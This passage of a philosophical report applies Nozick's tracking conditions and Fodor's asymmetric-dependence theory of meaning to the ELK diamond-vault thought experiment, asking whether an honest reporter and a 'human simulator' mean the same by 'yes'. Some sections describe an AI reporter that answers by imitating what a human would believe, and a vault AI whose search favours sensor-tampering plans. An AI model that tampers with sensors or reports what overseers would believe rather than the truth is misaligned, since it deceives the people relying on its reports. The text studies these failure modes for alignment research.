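People also have thoughts about tomorrow, so this is a general difficulty for causal theories. One reply is that the state of the vault and the chosen actions cause both today's forecast and tomorrow's outcome, and that this indirect connection is enough for the forecast to represent the outcome. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that any causal theory of representation has to accept several kinds of causal connection, and that being able to do so counts in favour of theories based on information.

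Demski approaches forecasts through the notion of knowledge, which the original ELK report uses but does not define. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows a proposition p when four conditions hold:

1. p is true.
2. The person believes p.
3. If p were false, the person would not believe it.
4. If p were true, the person would believe it.

The last two conditions say that the belief *tracks* the truth, but it is unclear what "if p were false" means for a forecast. Demski imagines a predictor that sees someone push the first domino in a long row and knows that nothing will get in the way, so it knows that the last domino will fall. If we intervened and held up the last domino, the predictor would still expect it to fall, because it has seen only the push. If condition 3 is about interventions like this, the predictor fails it and so doesn't know that the last domino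 will fall, which seems wrong.

Demski therefore prefers conditional probabilities. We look at the cases in which the last domino stays up, instead of forcing it to stay up. Suppose that someone pushes the first domino in 500 of 1,000 trials, and the whole row falls in all but one of those, when a domino sticks. The last domino then stays up in 501 trials, and in 500 of them nobody pushed the first one, so the predictor didn't expect a fall. Given that the last domino stays up, the probability that the predictor doesn't expect it to fall is 500/501, or about 99.8%, so the forecast tracks the truth very well.

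This objection applies only to interventions on the forecast event. If we instead prevented the push at the other end of the row, both the forecast and the outcome would change.

Barrington (2020), in *Where Tracking Loses Traction*, discusses a case with the same structure. Someone sees lightning and expects thunder. If we suppose the lightning struck but made no thunder, the person would still expect thunder, so the belief doesn't track the truth. To count it as knowledge, Nozick has to reason backwards and suppose that without thunder there would have been no lightning, which philosophers call a backtracking counterfactual.

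Barrington argues that Nozick can't always do this, because Nozick looks at the possible worlds most similar to ours. An official might order a nuclear strike that wipes out a country, and conclude that Frank, a friend living there, is dead. The only way to survive was an absurd routine involving tin foil and tomato juice that nobody knew about. A world in which Frank happened to be doing this is more like ours than a world in which the whole country was spared. The official would still believe that Frank was dead if he had survived this way, so on Nozick's theory the official doesn't know that Frank is dead.

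Conditional probabilities give a better answer. If we learned that Frank was alive, it would be far more likely that the strike had never happened than that Frank had stumbled on the routine. Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, had already restated Nozick's tracking conditions in this form:

- Pr(the person does not believe p, given that p is false) is above a threshold s.
- Pr(the person believes p, given that p is true) is above a threshold t.

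The thresholds depend on how bad each kind of error is for whoever is judging the belief. Roush prefers probability to similarity because what matters is what a person would believe in situations that might well arise. A cosmic ray could in principle vaporise a tree and then look exactly like it, but this is too improbable to stop anyone from knowing that there is a tree in front of them.

Demski also has a practical reason for using conditional probabilities. The owner wants to know whether to trust the reporter, and a high correlation between "the diamond is there" and "the reporter says the diamond is there" is enough for that. In the 100 cases above, both reporters say "yes" whenever the diamond is there. In the 40 cases where it is missing, the honest reporter never says "yes", but the human simulator does so 10 times, so the simulator scores 75% (30 out of 40) on Roush's first condition.

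Demski warns that a high correlation in training may not last once the system is in use. In the vault, for example, the AI searches for actions whose forecasts look good, so a kind of tampering that never occurred in training could become common as the search improves. By contrast, it is reasonable to ignore the cosmic ray because nothing makes such events more common.

Tracking can also serve as a theory of meaning, and Demski describes a version in which a belief means an event to the extent that it tracks whether the event happens. Demski concedes that this theory associates a statement with a cloud of probabilities rather than one specific meaning. If we apply the theory only to the training cases, "yes" means "the diamond is there" and "the screen shows a diamond" to the same extent.

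## How does Fodor's asymmetric-dependence test work, and what are the objections to it?

Fodor accepts that a horse on a dark night can make the farmer think "cow", but argues that it does so only because it looks like a cow and cows make the farmer think "cow". If cows didn't have this effect, the horse wouldn't either. But the farmer could stop confusing horses with cows and still think "cow" in front of a cow.

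Fodor states this as a relation between causal laws. Let C be the law that cows cause "cow", and H the law that horses on dark nights cause "cow". As Cohen explains, H depends asymmetrically on C when two things are true:

- If C did not hold, H would not hold either.
- If H did not hold, C would still hold.

Both conditions seem true of the farmer, so "cow" means cow and the thought about the horse is a mistake. If the first were false, horses would cause "cow" independently of cows. If the second were false, neither law would be more basic than the other. Either way, the test would give no reason to exclude horses from the content of "cow".

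The test must also exclude "cow or horse on a dark night" as the meaning of "cow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the law that cows cause "cow" with the law that cows or horses do. If cows stopped causing "cow", the second law would fail too, because horses cause "cow" only because cows do. If the second law failed because horses stopped causing "cow", cows would still cause it. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* say that Fodor explained this step differently in 1987 and in 1990, and that neither explanation is quite this one.

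### From *Psychosemantics* to *The Elm and the Expert*

Fodor first published the theory in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He started from a strong form of the crude causal theory, on which all cows, and only cows, cause "cow". Asymmetric dependence deals with "only". "All" is harder, because most cows never make anyone think anything. *Covariance II* explains why Fodor could not just drop "all". If some cows cause "cow" and others don't, the symbol might mean just the ones that do, such as the black-and-white ones. So Fodor needed a theory on which any cow could cause "cow" in the right circumstances. He argued that a theory can refer to whatever mechanism makes this happen without describing how it works.

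The fullest version appears in "A Theory of Content, II", an essay from 1990. The laws in this version hold only when other things are equal, so a cow that nobody sees in a dark barn is not an exception. "Cow" means cow if:

1. It is a law that cows cause "cow".
2. Cows have actually caused some occurrences of "cow".
3. If anything else actually causes "cow", by virtue of being the kind of thing it is, then its doing so depends asymmetrically on cows causing "cow".
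4. Things other than cows have actually caused some occurrences of "cow".

Cohen lists the first three conditions, and Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, adds the fourth from other pages of the same essay. Without the fourth condition, anything with only one kind of cause would pass the test. If only fire caused smoke, condition 3 would have nothing to exclude, and smoke would have content the way a thought does.

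Condition 2 is the requirement about actual history. In the first version of the theory, a symbol's content depended only on what would cause the symbol, so if nobody could tell H2O from XYZ, the imaginary look-alike of water, "water" could equally well mean either. Fodor therefore proposed, in a passage that Boghossian quotes, to "let the actual histories of tokenings count too", where a tokening is an occurrence of a symbol. Condition 2 excludes XYZ because it has never caused anyone to think "water".

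This remedy makes it harder to explain thoughts about unicorns. There can be a law that unicorns cause "unicorn" even though there are no unicorns, provided that a unicorn would cause the symbol if one existed. But no unicorn has ever caused it, so "unicorn" fails condition 2. The symbol would have to get its content from simpler symbols, such as those for horses and horns. Boghossian sees no good reason to think that every symbol for something non-existent is built from simpler ones.

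Lynne Rudder Baker argues that "unicorn" is a problem even without condition 2. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, describes her example of the "shunicorn", a small zebra with a horn in the middle of its forehead that looks just like a unicorn. Shunicorns would also cause people to use the word "unicorn". To exclude them from the word's meaning, Fodor must explain why the link between shunicorns and the word would depend on the link between unicorns and the word, and not the reverse. Since neither animal exists, it is hard to see what the explanation could be.

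Cohen notes that Fodor revised and extended the theory in two appendices to *The Elm and the Expert* (1994). Brook (1997), in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*, takes the book's central problem to be whether thinking can still be computation, and whether the computations can keep track of content, if content is a relation between the brain and the world.

### Pavlov's bell

Historical dependence isn't enough to give a response meaning. Food makes a dog salivate, and Pavlov rang a bell at feeding time until the bell alone had the same effect. The bell makes the dog salivate only because food did, whereas food would have done so without the bell. If this kind of dependence were enough, salivation would mean food and salivating at the bell would be a false judgement about food, but salivation is not a thought and can't be true or false.

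Fodor responds by requiring the dependence to hold at a single time. If the law that cows cause "cow" breaks at a given moment, the law that horses cause "cow" must break at that same moment. Pavlov's dog fails this test. Once the dog has been trained, the bell would still make it salivate for a while even if food stopped doing so, because the training has given the bell its own connection to salivation.

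This requirement also helps with symbols that people learn indirectly. Suppose a child learns "aardvark" entirely from pictures. Real aardvarks came to cause the child's symbol only because pictures already did. Fodor thinks that once the child has the symbol, the dependence is reversed, and pictures cause it only because aardvarks do.

*Covariance II* gives a harder case. A tribe needs mice for a potion, but mice are so rare that children practise catching shrews instead. One of them, Broomhilda, has never seen a mouse and would not recognise one. Shrews trigger a symbol in her head only because the tribe wanted her to catch mice, and mice would trigger it only because she trained on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, so the theory seems to imply that the symbol means "shrew or mouse", but intuitively it means "mouse". *Covariance II* considers Fodor's reply that only present dependence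 matters, and finds it rather ad hoc. It is also unclear whether the reply helps, because Broomhilda still can't tell the two animals apart, so if she stopped responding to one, she may also stop responding to the other.

Dependence at a time also raises a problem about milk. Uslu reports Aytekin and Sayan's argument that Fodor wrongly treats milk and horses as the same kind of cause. Horses cause "cow" because they share visible features with cows, but milk doesn't look like a cow. If cows suddenly stopped causing "cow", a glass of milk might still cause it through an association the person already has. Milk would then be like Pavlov's bell, and "cow" would fail condition 3.

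### What it means to break a law

To break a law, in Fodor's sense, is to suppose that a causal link is missing and ask what else would change, since nobody can actually remove a law of psychology. The answer depends on how we suppose the link came to be missing. Philosophers usually choose the possible world most like ours in which it is missing, and call this the "closest" or "nearest" world. Fodor distrusted explaining laws in terms of possible worlds, but he did so when he had to.

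Ned Block raised an early objection, which Mariano quotes from Fodor's essay, that the letters "cow" could have meant tree. In a world where they did, trees would cause "cow" and cows would not, so other causes of "cow" do not always depend on cows. Fodor replied that Block had made two changes, removing the link from cows and adding one from trees. The theory compares worlds that are otherwise as similar as possible. It requires that some world where only cows cause "cow" be closer to ours than any world where something else causes "cow" and cows don't.

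Mariano answers that independent links already exist. Someone may remember a tree with the letters "cow" carved into its bark, and that memory may link trees to those letters whether or not cows are linked to them. Fodor could try to set this aside as a problem about written letters, but mental symbols may have independent causes too.

*Covariance II* makes a more basic objection, using mice and shrews. In the farmer's case, the objection starts from the idea that a cow, or a horse on a dark night, produces a cow-like appearance, which then causes "cow". This chain could break in several places.

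| What changes | Do cows still cause "cow"? | Do horses on dark nights still cause "cow"? |
|---|---|---|
| A cow-like appearance no longer causes "cow" | no | no |
| A disease makes cows look different | no | yes |
| The farmer learns to tell horses from cows at night | yes | no |

Fodor needs horses to stop causing "cow" when cows stop causing it. That happens if the appearance stops causing "cow", but not if cows look different. He also needs cows to keep causing "cow" when horses stop. That happens if the farmer learns to tell the animals apart, but not if the appearance stops causing "cow". So Fodor has to break the two laws at different points. If both break between the appearance and the symbol, each depends on the other, and if both break between the animal and the appearance, neither depends on the other.

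*Covariance II* concedes that Fodor could simply specify how to break each law, but expresses doubt that the resulting theory would explain anything, because it is hard to believe that "cow" means cow *because of* such a complicated pair of suppositions.

Fodor avoids the need for two rules by comparing the world in which the farmer learns the difference with the one in which cows look different. Teaching one farmer seems a smaller change than altering every cow, so the comparison favors cows. But this result depends on how we measure the size of a change and on whether the farmer can learn the difference at all. *Covariance II* suggests that learning about shrews might just make people unsure whenever they saw a shrew or a mouse.

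Boghossian asks what "closer" means here, using "water" as the test case. Fodor says that to reach a world where only H2O causes "water", we have to make H2O and XYZ distinguishable. To reach a world where only XYZ does, we also have to change people's disposition to use "water" for the same kind of stuff as their local samples. The XYZ world requires one more change, so the H2O world is closer.

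Boghossian replies that the changes need not be the same size. Perhaps a tiny change to the human nose would let people smell XYZ, while making H2O unmistakable would require large changes to people and their surroundings. Suppose the change to the nose has size 1, the changes needed for H2O have size 10, and changing the disposition has size 2. The XYZ world requires changing both the nose and the disposition, so it is at a distance of 3, while the H2O world is at a distance of 10. "Water" would then mean XYZ. Fodor could avoid this by giving extra weight to changes in what people intend by "water", but then the measure of distance would rely on content, which the theory is supposed to explain.

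### A sufficient condition, not a method of discovery

Fodor offers his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary. Anything that meets them has the content they assign, but a symbol that fails them might get its content in some other way. Cohen quotes Fodor as saying that it is enough to show what a symbol would mean if certain conditions held, without showing that they do. Fodor wants to show how a purely physical thing *could* mean something.

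To refute the theory outright, a critic therefore needs a symbol that meets all the conditions but means something other than what the theory implies. Showing that "cow" fails the conditions in real people is less damaging. But if nearly every real symbol failed them, the theory would explain little about human thought.

The theory says which facts about causal laws would give "cow" its content, but not how anyone could discover those facts. Boghossian thinks this difficulty is serious. He argues that asymmetric dependence commits Fodor to a possible situation in which only cows cause "cow". If something else also caused "cow" in every nearby world where cows did, nothing would show that the symbol depended on cows alone rather than on cows in combination with one of those other causes.

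Fodor admits that there must be such a situation, but says that it requires breaking some of the actual laws of psychology, whereas the good light and close range of earlier theories can occur under those laws. Boghossian grants this difference but thinks it doesn't affect his objections.

One objection is that we could never recognise a situation in which only magpies could cause the thought "magpie", because almost anything can cause almost any thought in someone with the right background beliefs. For example, a person might see a currawong, an Australian bird, and think "magpie" because they believe there are no currawongs in Australia. Someone else might make the same mistake because the Pope said the bird was a magpie. We would have to rule out every belief that could lead to such a mistake. There is no end to these beliefs, and we would already need a theory of content to identify them.

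### Electrodes

Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argued in the early 1990s that some causes of "cow" do not depend on cows at all:

1. For "cow" to mean cow under the theory, every other actual cause of "cow" must depend on cows causing it.
2. "Cow" is a pattern of activity in the brain.
3. Electrodes in the right places could produce that pattern directly, and so might a blow to the head, a drug or a tumour.
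4. They would still have this effect if cows did not cause "cow".
5. So where such causes operate, "cow" fails condition 3.

One reply is to deny the fourth premise and say that even an electrode produces the pattern of activity only because cows do. Uslu considers this reply but finds no concrete evidence for it. It is hard to see why an electric current would stop producing the pattern just because cows had stopped producing it.

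Another reply relies on the word "actual" in the first premise. Most people never have electrodes in their brains, so electrodes are not among the actual causes of their thoughts. But then, if a surgeon triggered a patient's "cow" symbol just once with an electrode, the symbol would no longer meet the conditions, even though the patient could think about cows as well as before.

A defender might also exclude electrodes by limiting which occurrences of a symbol count. Cohen notes that, in another paper from 1990, Fodor applies the theory only to "labelling" uses, as when someone sees an animal and thinks "that is a cow". A symbol triggered by an electrode does not seem to label anything. But Fodor would have to explain labelling without using the notion of meaning, and labelling itself seems to involve meaning.

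The electrode objection is that Fodor's conditions may assign no content to many ordinary symbols. It does not show that they assign the wrong content, because the conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary.

### Jade and other look-alikes

What people call jade is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which nobody could once tell apart. Suppose that someone at that time had a symbol, "jade", that both minerals caused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes through the possible contents:

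1. If jadeite did not cause "jade", nephrite wouldn't either, because they seemed exactly alike.
2. For the same reason, if nephrite did not cause "jade", jadeite wouldn't either.
3. So the dependence runs both ways, and "jade" can mean neither jadeite alone nor nephrite alone.
4. It can't mean jade in general either. Breaking the link with jade would break the links with both minerals, but breaking either of those links would also break the one with jade.

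Fodor's four conditions require other causes to depend asymmetrically on whatever the symbol means, and the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that jade in general does not meet this requirement. If so, it is not enough to reply that "jade" does apply to both minerals and the theory is therefore right not to choose between them. *Covariance II* similarly describes Fodor as holding that a symbol means "A or B" when two causes are on a par, but the four conditions include no such rule.

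The reply is also unattractive when only one of the look-alikes belongs in the content. Boghossian imagines a substance called ABC, which humans could tell apart from H2O only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole, where nobody could survive. If ABC exists only on Pluto and has never caused anyone to think "water", condition 2 excludes it. But if lakes and rivers contain traces of ABC, it will occasionally have caused people to think "water". Boghossian argues that the theory must then include ABC in the content of "water", because no human could ever tell it apart from H2O. He thinks ABC is really an impurity, like iron pyrites in a sample of gold.

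Fodor accepts that his theory ties content to what people can distinguish. He considers this harmless because the requirement applies only to things that have actually caused the symbol. Boghossian replies that if H2O and ABC are different, people should be able to think about one and not the other, wherever ABC is.

Better instruments eventually distinguished jadeite from nephrite, but some other pairs could never be separated. Wherever there is an aardvark, there are necessarily also undetached aardvark parts, such as a leg still on the animal. Cohen concludes that no law about aardvarks could hold without the corresponding law about their parts, so neither law can depend asymmetrically on the other. In *The Elm and the Expert*, Fodor tries to settle the symbol's content by looking at the inferences people make with thoughts that contain it. Cohen cites Gates and Ray, who criticize this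 solution.

### Does the asymmetry presuppose meaning?

The most general objection is that Fodor has the explanation backwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia finds versions of it in work by Seager, Adams and Aizawa, Wallis, and Gibson from 1993 to 1996. It runs as follows:

1. Asymmetric dependence is supposed to explain meaning, so it can't itself result from meaning.
2. An occurrence of "cow" is a chemical and electrical event in the brain, and many things could presumably cause such an event without any help from cows.
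3. So we need an explanation of why horses cause it only because cows do.
4. The natural explanation is that "cow" means cow and the farmer mistakes the horse for a cow.
5. That explanation relies on meaning, so unless there is a better one, the theory is circular.

A defender can instead explain the farmer's case without mentioning meaning. Horses on dark nights look like cows, and the cow-like appearance causes "cow". But this explanation makes the appearance itself a candidate for the content of "cow", and *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (Adams and Aizawa, 1997) challenges Fodor's two reasons for excluding it. The explanation also doesn't account for why milk makes someone think of cows.

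Fodor could also reply that he doesn't have to explain the asymmetry. Cohen notes that Fodor sometimes treats asymmetric dependence as a basic feature of the world. Fodor took a similar line in *Psychosemantics* about how protons cause the symbol "proton". A physicist detects protons using theories and instruments, so the causal chain passes through many states that already have content. Fodor said this didn't matter, because the theory requires only a reliable link between protons and "proton", however that link works.

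*Covariance II* compares this with someone who claims that objects are hot because they contain "caloric". When asked what caloric is, the person says it is whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove. This answer isn't circular, but it doesn't tell us what caloric is. Similarly, Fodor may describe a link without using words for meaning and still not explain what meaning is.

Cohen adds that the phrase "other things being equal" may already presuppose meaning. Looking through a microscope prevents aardvarks from causing "aardvark", but paramecia, which are single-celled, can cause "paramecium" only if one looks through a microscope. So we seem to need to know what a symbol means to know which circumstances to hold fixed for it. The person's other beliefs matter too, since someone who thinks that aardvarks are too small to see may not think "aardvark" in front of one.

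### Where the debate stands

The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that no causal theory is generally agreed to separate the causes that determine content from other causes without relying on meaning. Cohen thinks many disputes over Fodor's theory are hard to settle because it is unclear how to evaluate claims about what would happen if a law did not hold. Treating the dependence as basic makes these claims even harder to evaluate.

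Robert Rupert's "best test" theory, published in 1999, avoids such claims by using only a person's actual encounters with things. It covers symbols for natural kinds, such as animals and chemical substances. On this theory, a symbol means the kind that causes it in the highest proportion of encounters. Suppose a symbol occurs in 4 of 6 encounters with one kind of animal, 3 of 3 with another, and 1 of 4 with a third. The symbol means the second kind, even though the first has caused it more times. Electrodes that were never used don't count, and "cow or horse on a dark night" is not a natural kind. But the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may make a child think "pig" more reliably than a real pig does. If such questions count as a natural kind, the child's "pig" would mean the question.

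Uslu defends Fodor's theory, arguing that it may be able to overcome the problems of unicorns, electrodes and wild causes such as milk. Others doubt that any theory of this kind can assign precise enough contents. A blog post, *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, reported a view among philosophers at Rutgers University, where Fodor taught, that the project had failed. Frances Egan, a Rutgers philosopher, replied that she did not recall any claim about "accepted wisdom" there, and that for all she knew Fodor still thought his theory worked. Her own point was that the relations proposed by informational and evolutionary theories hold equally between a thought and cows and between that thought and undetached cow parts.

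## What does the test say about each reporter?

We can apply Fodor's test to the vault by treating the answer "yes" to "Is the diamond there?" as the symbol and asking which of its causes gives it its content. Neither Fodor nor Christiano and colleagues did this, so the derivations here are original to this report.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that causal theories distinguish derived from underived meaning. The sign "%" has derived meaning because it means percent only by an arrangement among people, whereas a thought about percentages needs no such arrangement. Both reporters' "yes" has the derived meaning that the diamond is there, since English speakers use the word that way. But Fodor's test is about what "yes" would mean if its causes alone determined its meaning, so the word's English meaning doesn't settle the result.

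In the toy model, D means that the diamond is there, T means that there is undetectable tampering, and V means that the screen shows a diamond. We assume for now that the predictor is never wrong about any of these. We also treat D as a fact about the present, which avoids the question of how a future event could cause an answer. The predictor uses earlier footage and the vault's actions as well as the current picture, so it can register that the diamond is gone even when the picture shows one.

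Three causal laws could hold for a reporter:

- The diamond law: diamonds cause "yes".
- The tampering law: undetectable tampering causes "yes".
- The picture law: a picture of a diamond on the screen causes "yes".

All three laws hold for the human simulator. Only the diamond law holds for the honest reporter, which answers "no" when the screen shows a forged picture and the diamond is gone.

### If diamonds looked different

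Suppose that diamonds looked like grey pebbles on camera, and that people still expected them to sparkle. (If people had learned the new look, diamonds would still cause "yes", and we would not have broken the diamond law.) For the human simulator, the test then runs as follows:

1. A diamond now puts a grey pebble on the screen, so the simulator answers "no" and the diamond law fails.
2. Tampering still puts a sparkling diamond on the screen, so the simulator answers "yes" and the tampering law holds.
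3. The picture law holds too, since nothing has changed between the screen and the answer.
4. So the other two laws do not depend on the diamond law, and "yes" does not mean that the diamond is there.

The picture law passes the test. If pictures of diamonds stopped causing "yes", the diamond law and the tampering law would both fail, because diamonds and tampering affect the simulator only through the picture. But the picture law would still hold if either of the others failed, whether because diamonds looked different or because someone repaired the camera's software so that tampering no longer worked. Both of the other laws therefore depend asymmetrically on the picture law, and the simulator's "yes" means "it looks like a diamond".

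Grey diamonds also separate two contents that coincided in the original toy model, "the screen shows a diamond" and "diamond or undetectable tampering". When there is a grey diamond in the vault and no tampering, the disjunction is true but the simulator answers "no", so its answers follow the picture on the screen.

In the earlier example of 100 cases, the simulator answers "yes" 70 times. If "yes" means that the screen shows a diamond, all 70 answers are true, including the 10 that lead to the owner losing a diamond.

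The honest reporter doesn't read the screen, and we are assuming that the predictor stays right about diamonds whatever they look like, so diamonds still cause the honest reporter to answer "yes". The diamond law is therefore intact, and the supposition can't show what would happen without it. To test the honest reporter, we have to break the law somewhere else.

### If the answering rule changed

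If we leave diamonds as they are and change the human simulator so that it answers "no" whatever the screen shows, the diamond law, the tampering law and the picture law all fail at once. Breaking the tampering law in this way also breaks the diamond law, so neither is more basic than the other, as with the two minerals once called jade, and the test gives the simulator's "yes" no content. "Diamond or undetectable tampering" can't be its content either, because the law that links it to "yes" fails at the same time.

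We can change the honest reporter in the same way, so that it ignores the predictor's diamond variable and always answers "no". This breaks the diamond law, and the honest reporter never had a tampering law that could break with it. But the honest reporter fails Fodor's fourth condition, which requires something other than diamonds to have caused "yes" as well. In the toy model, nothing else outside the machine ever makes it say "yes".

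We can fix this with a small addition to the model. Let L mean that the vault's door is locked, and assume that the door affects the predictor only through the diamond. A locked door keeps the diamond in place, and the diamond's presence makes the honest reporter answer "yes", so locked doors cause "yes" too. The honest reporter now meets the fourth condition. But if we break the door law and the diamond law at the answering rule, they fail together, and the honest reporter's "yes" has no content either.

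### Fodor's own comparison

Fodor wouldn't break both laws at the same point. In the farmer's case, the horse causes "cow" only because it passes for a cow. In the same way, one might say that a forged picture causes "yes" only because it passes for a picture of a real diamond. The argument for the simulator would then be:

1. Suppose that a real diamond's picture no longer made the simulator answer "yes". A forged picture looks exactly the same, so it would no longer do so either.
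2. Suppose instead that tampering stopped causing "yes", because a repair to the software made forged pictures flicker. Real diamonds would still cause it.
3. So the tampering law depends asymmetrically on the diamond law, and "yes" means that the diamond is there.

Of the simulator's 70 "yes" answers, 60 are now true and 10 are false.

The test gives the honest reporter's "yes" the same content. A lock could fail to keep the diamond in place while diamonds went on causing "yes". For locked doors to cause "yes" when diamonds did not, someone would have to build a new connection between the door and the predictor. The world where the lock fails is much closer to ours, so the door law depends on the diamond law and not the reverse. Both reporters' answers are therefore about the diamond, and they differ only in how reliably they are correct. All 60 of the honest reporter's "yes" answers are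 true.

| What we suppose | Human simulator's "yes" means | Its 70 "yes" answers | Honest reporter's "yes" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds look different | the screen shows a diamond | 70 true | no verdict, since diamonds still cause "yes" |
| The answering rule changes | nothing | neither true nor false | nothing |
| Fodor's comparison | the diamond is there | 60 true, 10 false | the diamond is there |

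The test exposes the human simulator if we suppose that diamonds look different. But Fodor needs a reason to suppose this for the simulator and something else for the farmer, because cows affect the farmer only through their appearance, just as diamonds affect the simulator only through the picture. If changing the look of things is the right way to break a law, the farmer's "cow" means "it looks like a cow", and the theory fails in the case it was designed for. If Fodor's comparison is right, the farmer's "cow" means cow, but the simulator's "yes" also means that the diamond is there, so the test doesn't expose the simulator.

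Fodor's comparison of which worlds are closest also probably doesn't favour the diamond. For the farmer, Fodor could say that teaching one person to tell horses from cows is a smaller change than altering every cow. In the vault, a filter over one lens could make every diamond look like a pebble, while a forged picture inserted after the lens would still show a diamond. Making the forgery visible might require physics that no human knows. The world in which only tampering causes "yes" may therefore be closer than the world in which only diamonds do.

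A defender could reply that a filter doesn't break the diamond law, because the law holds only when other things are equal and a filter would be an interference, like the darkness that hides a cow in a barn. But a software repair looks like an interference with the tampering law in the same sense, so the defender would have to explain why only the repair breaks a law.

The vault's AI raises a further difficulty because it can adapt. Christiano and colleagues point out that if training produces the human simulator, the AI again has an incentive to tamper with the vault's sensors. Its search favours whatever plans get a "yes", so if the simulator began answering "yes" to rubies instead of diamonds, the search would soon find plans that forged rubies. Tampering would then cause "yes" again without diamonds. Fodor's requirement that the dependence hold at a single time deals with this, because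 forged diamonds stop getting a "yes" at the same moment as real ones, when the rule changes, and the forged rubies come later.

### The picture as a rival

Fodor's comparison is between the diamond and tampering, but the picture is also a possible content. Roche and Sober note that the disjunction problem concerns simultaneous candidates, while the distality problem concerns earlier and later ones. Ruling out tampering as the content therefore does not settle whether the simulator's "yes" is about the diamond or about the picture that the diamond produces.

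The sensory-projection objection says that Fodor's test picks the later link. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains it with dogs, supposing for simplicity that dogs cause the symbol "dog" by producing just one visual pattern:

1. The pattern causes "dog", and this is a law.
2. If the pattern stopped causing "dog", dogs would stop causing it too.
3. If dogs came to look different, they would stop causing "dog", but the pattern would still cause it.
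4. So the law about dogs depends asymmetrically on the law about the pattern, and does so at a single time, as Fodor requires.
5. So "dog" means the pattern.

This is the same argument as the one about grey diamonds. The encyclopedia calls the assumption of a single pattern unrealistic for people and dogs, but the assumption is nearly true of the human simulator, which has one screen.

In "A Theory of Content, II", Fodor replied to the objection by arguing that a symbol has an open-ended set of nearer causes. A person can recognise a dog by its shape, its bark, its smell, its paw prints or a neighbour's remark, and can always learn another way. "Dog" does not mean any one of these, because the symbol would still occur without that one.

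It matters that the set is open-ended and not just large. If exactly 500 patterns could cause "dog", we could treat "one of these 500 patterns" as a single cause, and the earlier argument that "dog" doesn't mean dogs would still work. Dogs would cause "dog" only through those patterns, while the patterns would still cause it if dogs changed in every way that people can detect. If the list has no end, it is much less clear that "dog" has a single nearer cause that it could mean.

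Adams and Aizawa reject Fodor's reasoning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia argues that having many patterns changes the problem without solving it. If every link from dogs to the patterns broke, dogs would no longer cause "dog", but each pattern still would, so the laws about patterns do not depend on the law about dogs. If one pattern, the shape of a dog, stopped causing "dog", barking would still cause it, and so would dogs, by barking. No single law supports all the others, so the test gives "dog" no content. If this is right, Fodor's reply prevents "dog" from meaning a pattern but does not show that it means dog.

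### When a reporter reads one latent state

Even if the reply works for people, it helps little with a trained reporter. A screen has a fixed number of pixels, and each pixel can take a fixed number of values, so the set of pictures that would make the human simulator answer "yes" is enormous but finite, and it is fixed once training ends. Every diamond and every forgery must act through a single cause, the screen showing one of these pictures, so the simulator's "yes" means that the screen shows a diamond.

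This looks like good news for the owner. It gives Fodor a reason to treat the farmer and the simulator differently, since the farmer can learn new ways to recognise a cow and the simulator can only use its screen. Under the test, "cow" could then mean cow even though the simulator's "yes" is about a picture.

But the honest reporter has a narrow input too. It reads the predictor's latent state, and in the toy model it reads just one part of it, the diamond variable. Call this variable *d*. The sensory-projection argument applies to it step by step:

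1. When *d* is on, the honest reporter answers "yes", and this is a law.
2. If *d* stopped causing "yes", diamonds would stop causing it too, because they affect the honest reporter only through *d*.
3. If diamonds stopped turning *d* on, they would no longer cause "yes". But *d* would still cause it if something else, such as an engineer, turned it on.
4. So the diamond law depends asymmetrically on the law about *d*.
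5. So "yes" means "the predictor's diamond variable is on".

The remaining conditions hold as well. The variable *d* has actually caused "yes", and so has something other than *d*, namely diamonds.

In a real network, the predictor might spread what it has computed about the diamond across thousands of values. The set of nearer causes still isn't open-ended, because the reporter reads a fixed number of values, each stored to a limited precision. There is therefore a fixed set of latent states that make it answer "yes", and "the latent state is in this set" can replace "*d* is on" in every step.

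Diamonds could fail to turn *d* on, as step 3 supposes, because we assumed only that the predictor makes no mistakes in the cases we consider, not that it can't make any. Suppose instead that mistakes were impossible, so that there could never be a diamond without *d* being on, or the reverse. Then breaking either law would break the other, as with aardvarks and undetached aardvark parts, and the honest reporter's "yes" would have no content.

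A more promising defence appeals to the many routes by which information reaches the predictor. If the predictor has cameras, scales, door logs and a record of its own actions, and can infer the diamond's presence from many combinations of these, then no single reading causes every "yes". The honest reporter's "yes" therefore does not mean "camera 3 shows a diamond" or "the scales read 40 grams", which is an advantage over the human simulator. But this defence only rules out the causes that come before *d*, and not *d* itself, because all the routes pass through it.

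Perhaps, then, we should apply the test to *d* and let "yes" take its meaning from whatever variable the reporter reads. This has a precedent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, causal theorists usually explain the content of thoughts first, and then separately explain how words in a language such as English get their meaning. If *d* means that the diamond is there, the honest reporter's "yes" means this too. The human simulator reads the predictor's variable for V, so its "yes" means that the screen shows a diamond. The owner would have expected both verdicts.

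But "yes" can get its content from *d* only if *d* already has a content of its own. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, the predictor receives one stream of video and one sequence of actions. Both have a fixed format, so the inputs that turn *d* on form a closed list, just as the latent states did. By the same argument, *d* would mean that the predictor has received one of those inputs. Adding scales and door logs would make the list longer, but it would still be closed.

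People might be in a similar position, since an eye has a limited number of receptors. Fodor's best answer is probably that people keep learning, so a microscope or a new theory can let them detect things their senses couldn't. A reporter whose training has finished doesn't keep learning. One that kept learning from new instruments would have a better claim to be talking about the diamond, but engineers would find it harder to be sure that it stayed honest.

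Roche and Sober require a theory of content to allow for beliefs about things outside one's own body, not just outside one's own mind. The honest reporter's "yes" would meet only the weaker requirement, because *d* is outside the reporter but inside the same machine. As long as the predictor is never wrong, this makes no difference to the owner, because *d* is on in exactly the 60 cases where the diamond is there.

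### If training history counts

History plays a small part in Fodor's theory, because his conditions concern only causes that have actually produced the symbol. T is false in every training case, so when training ends, tampering has never caused a "yes". The test doesn't have to exclude tampering until a forged picture first gets a "yes". But the picture of a diamond is a rival from the start, because one was on the screen every time a diamond caused a "yes" in training.

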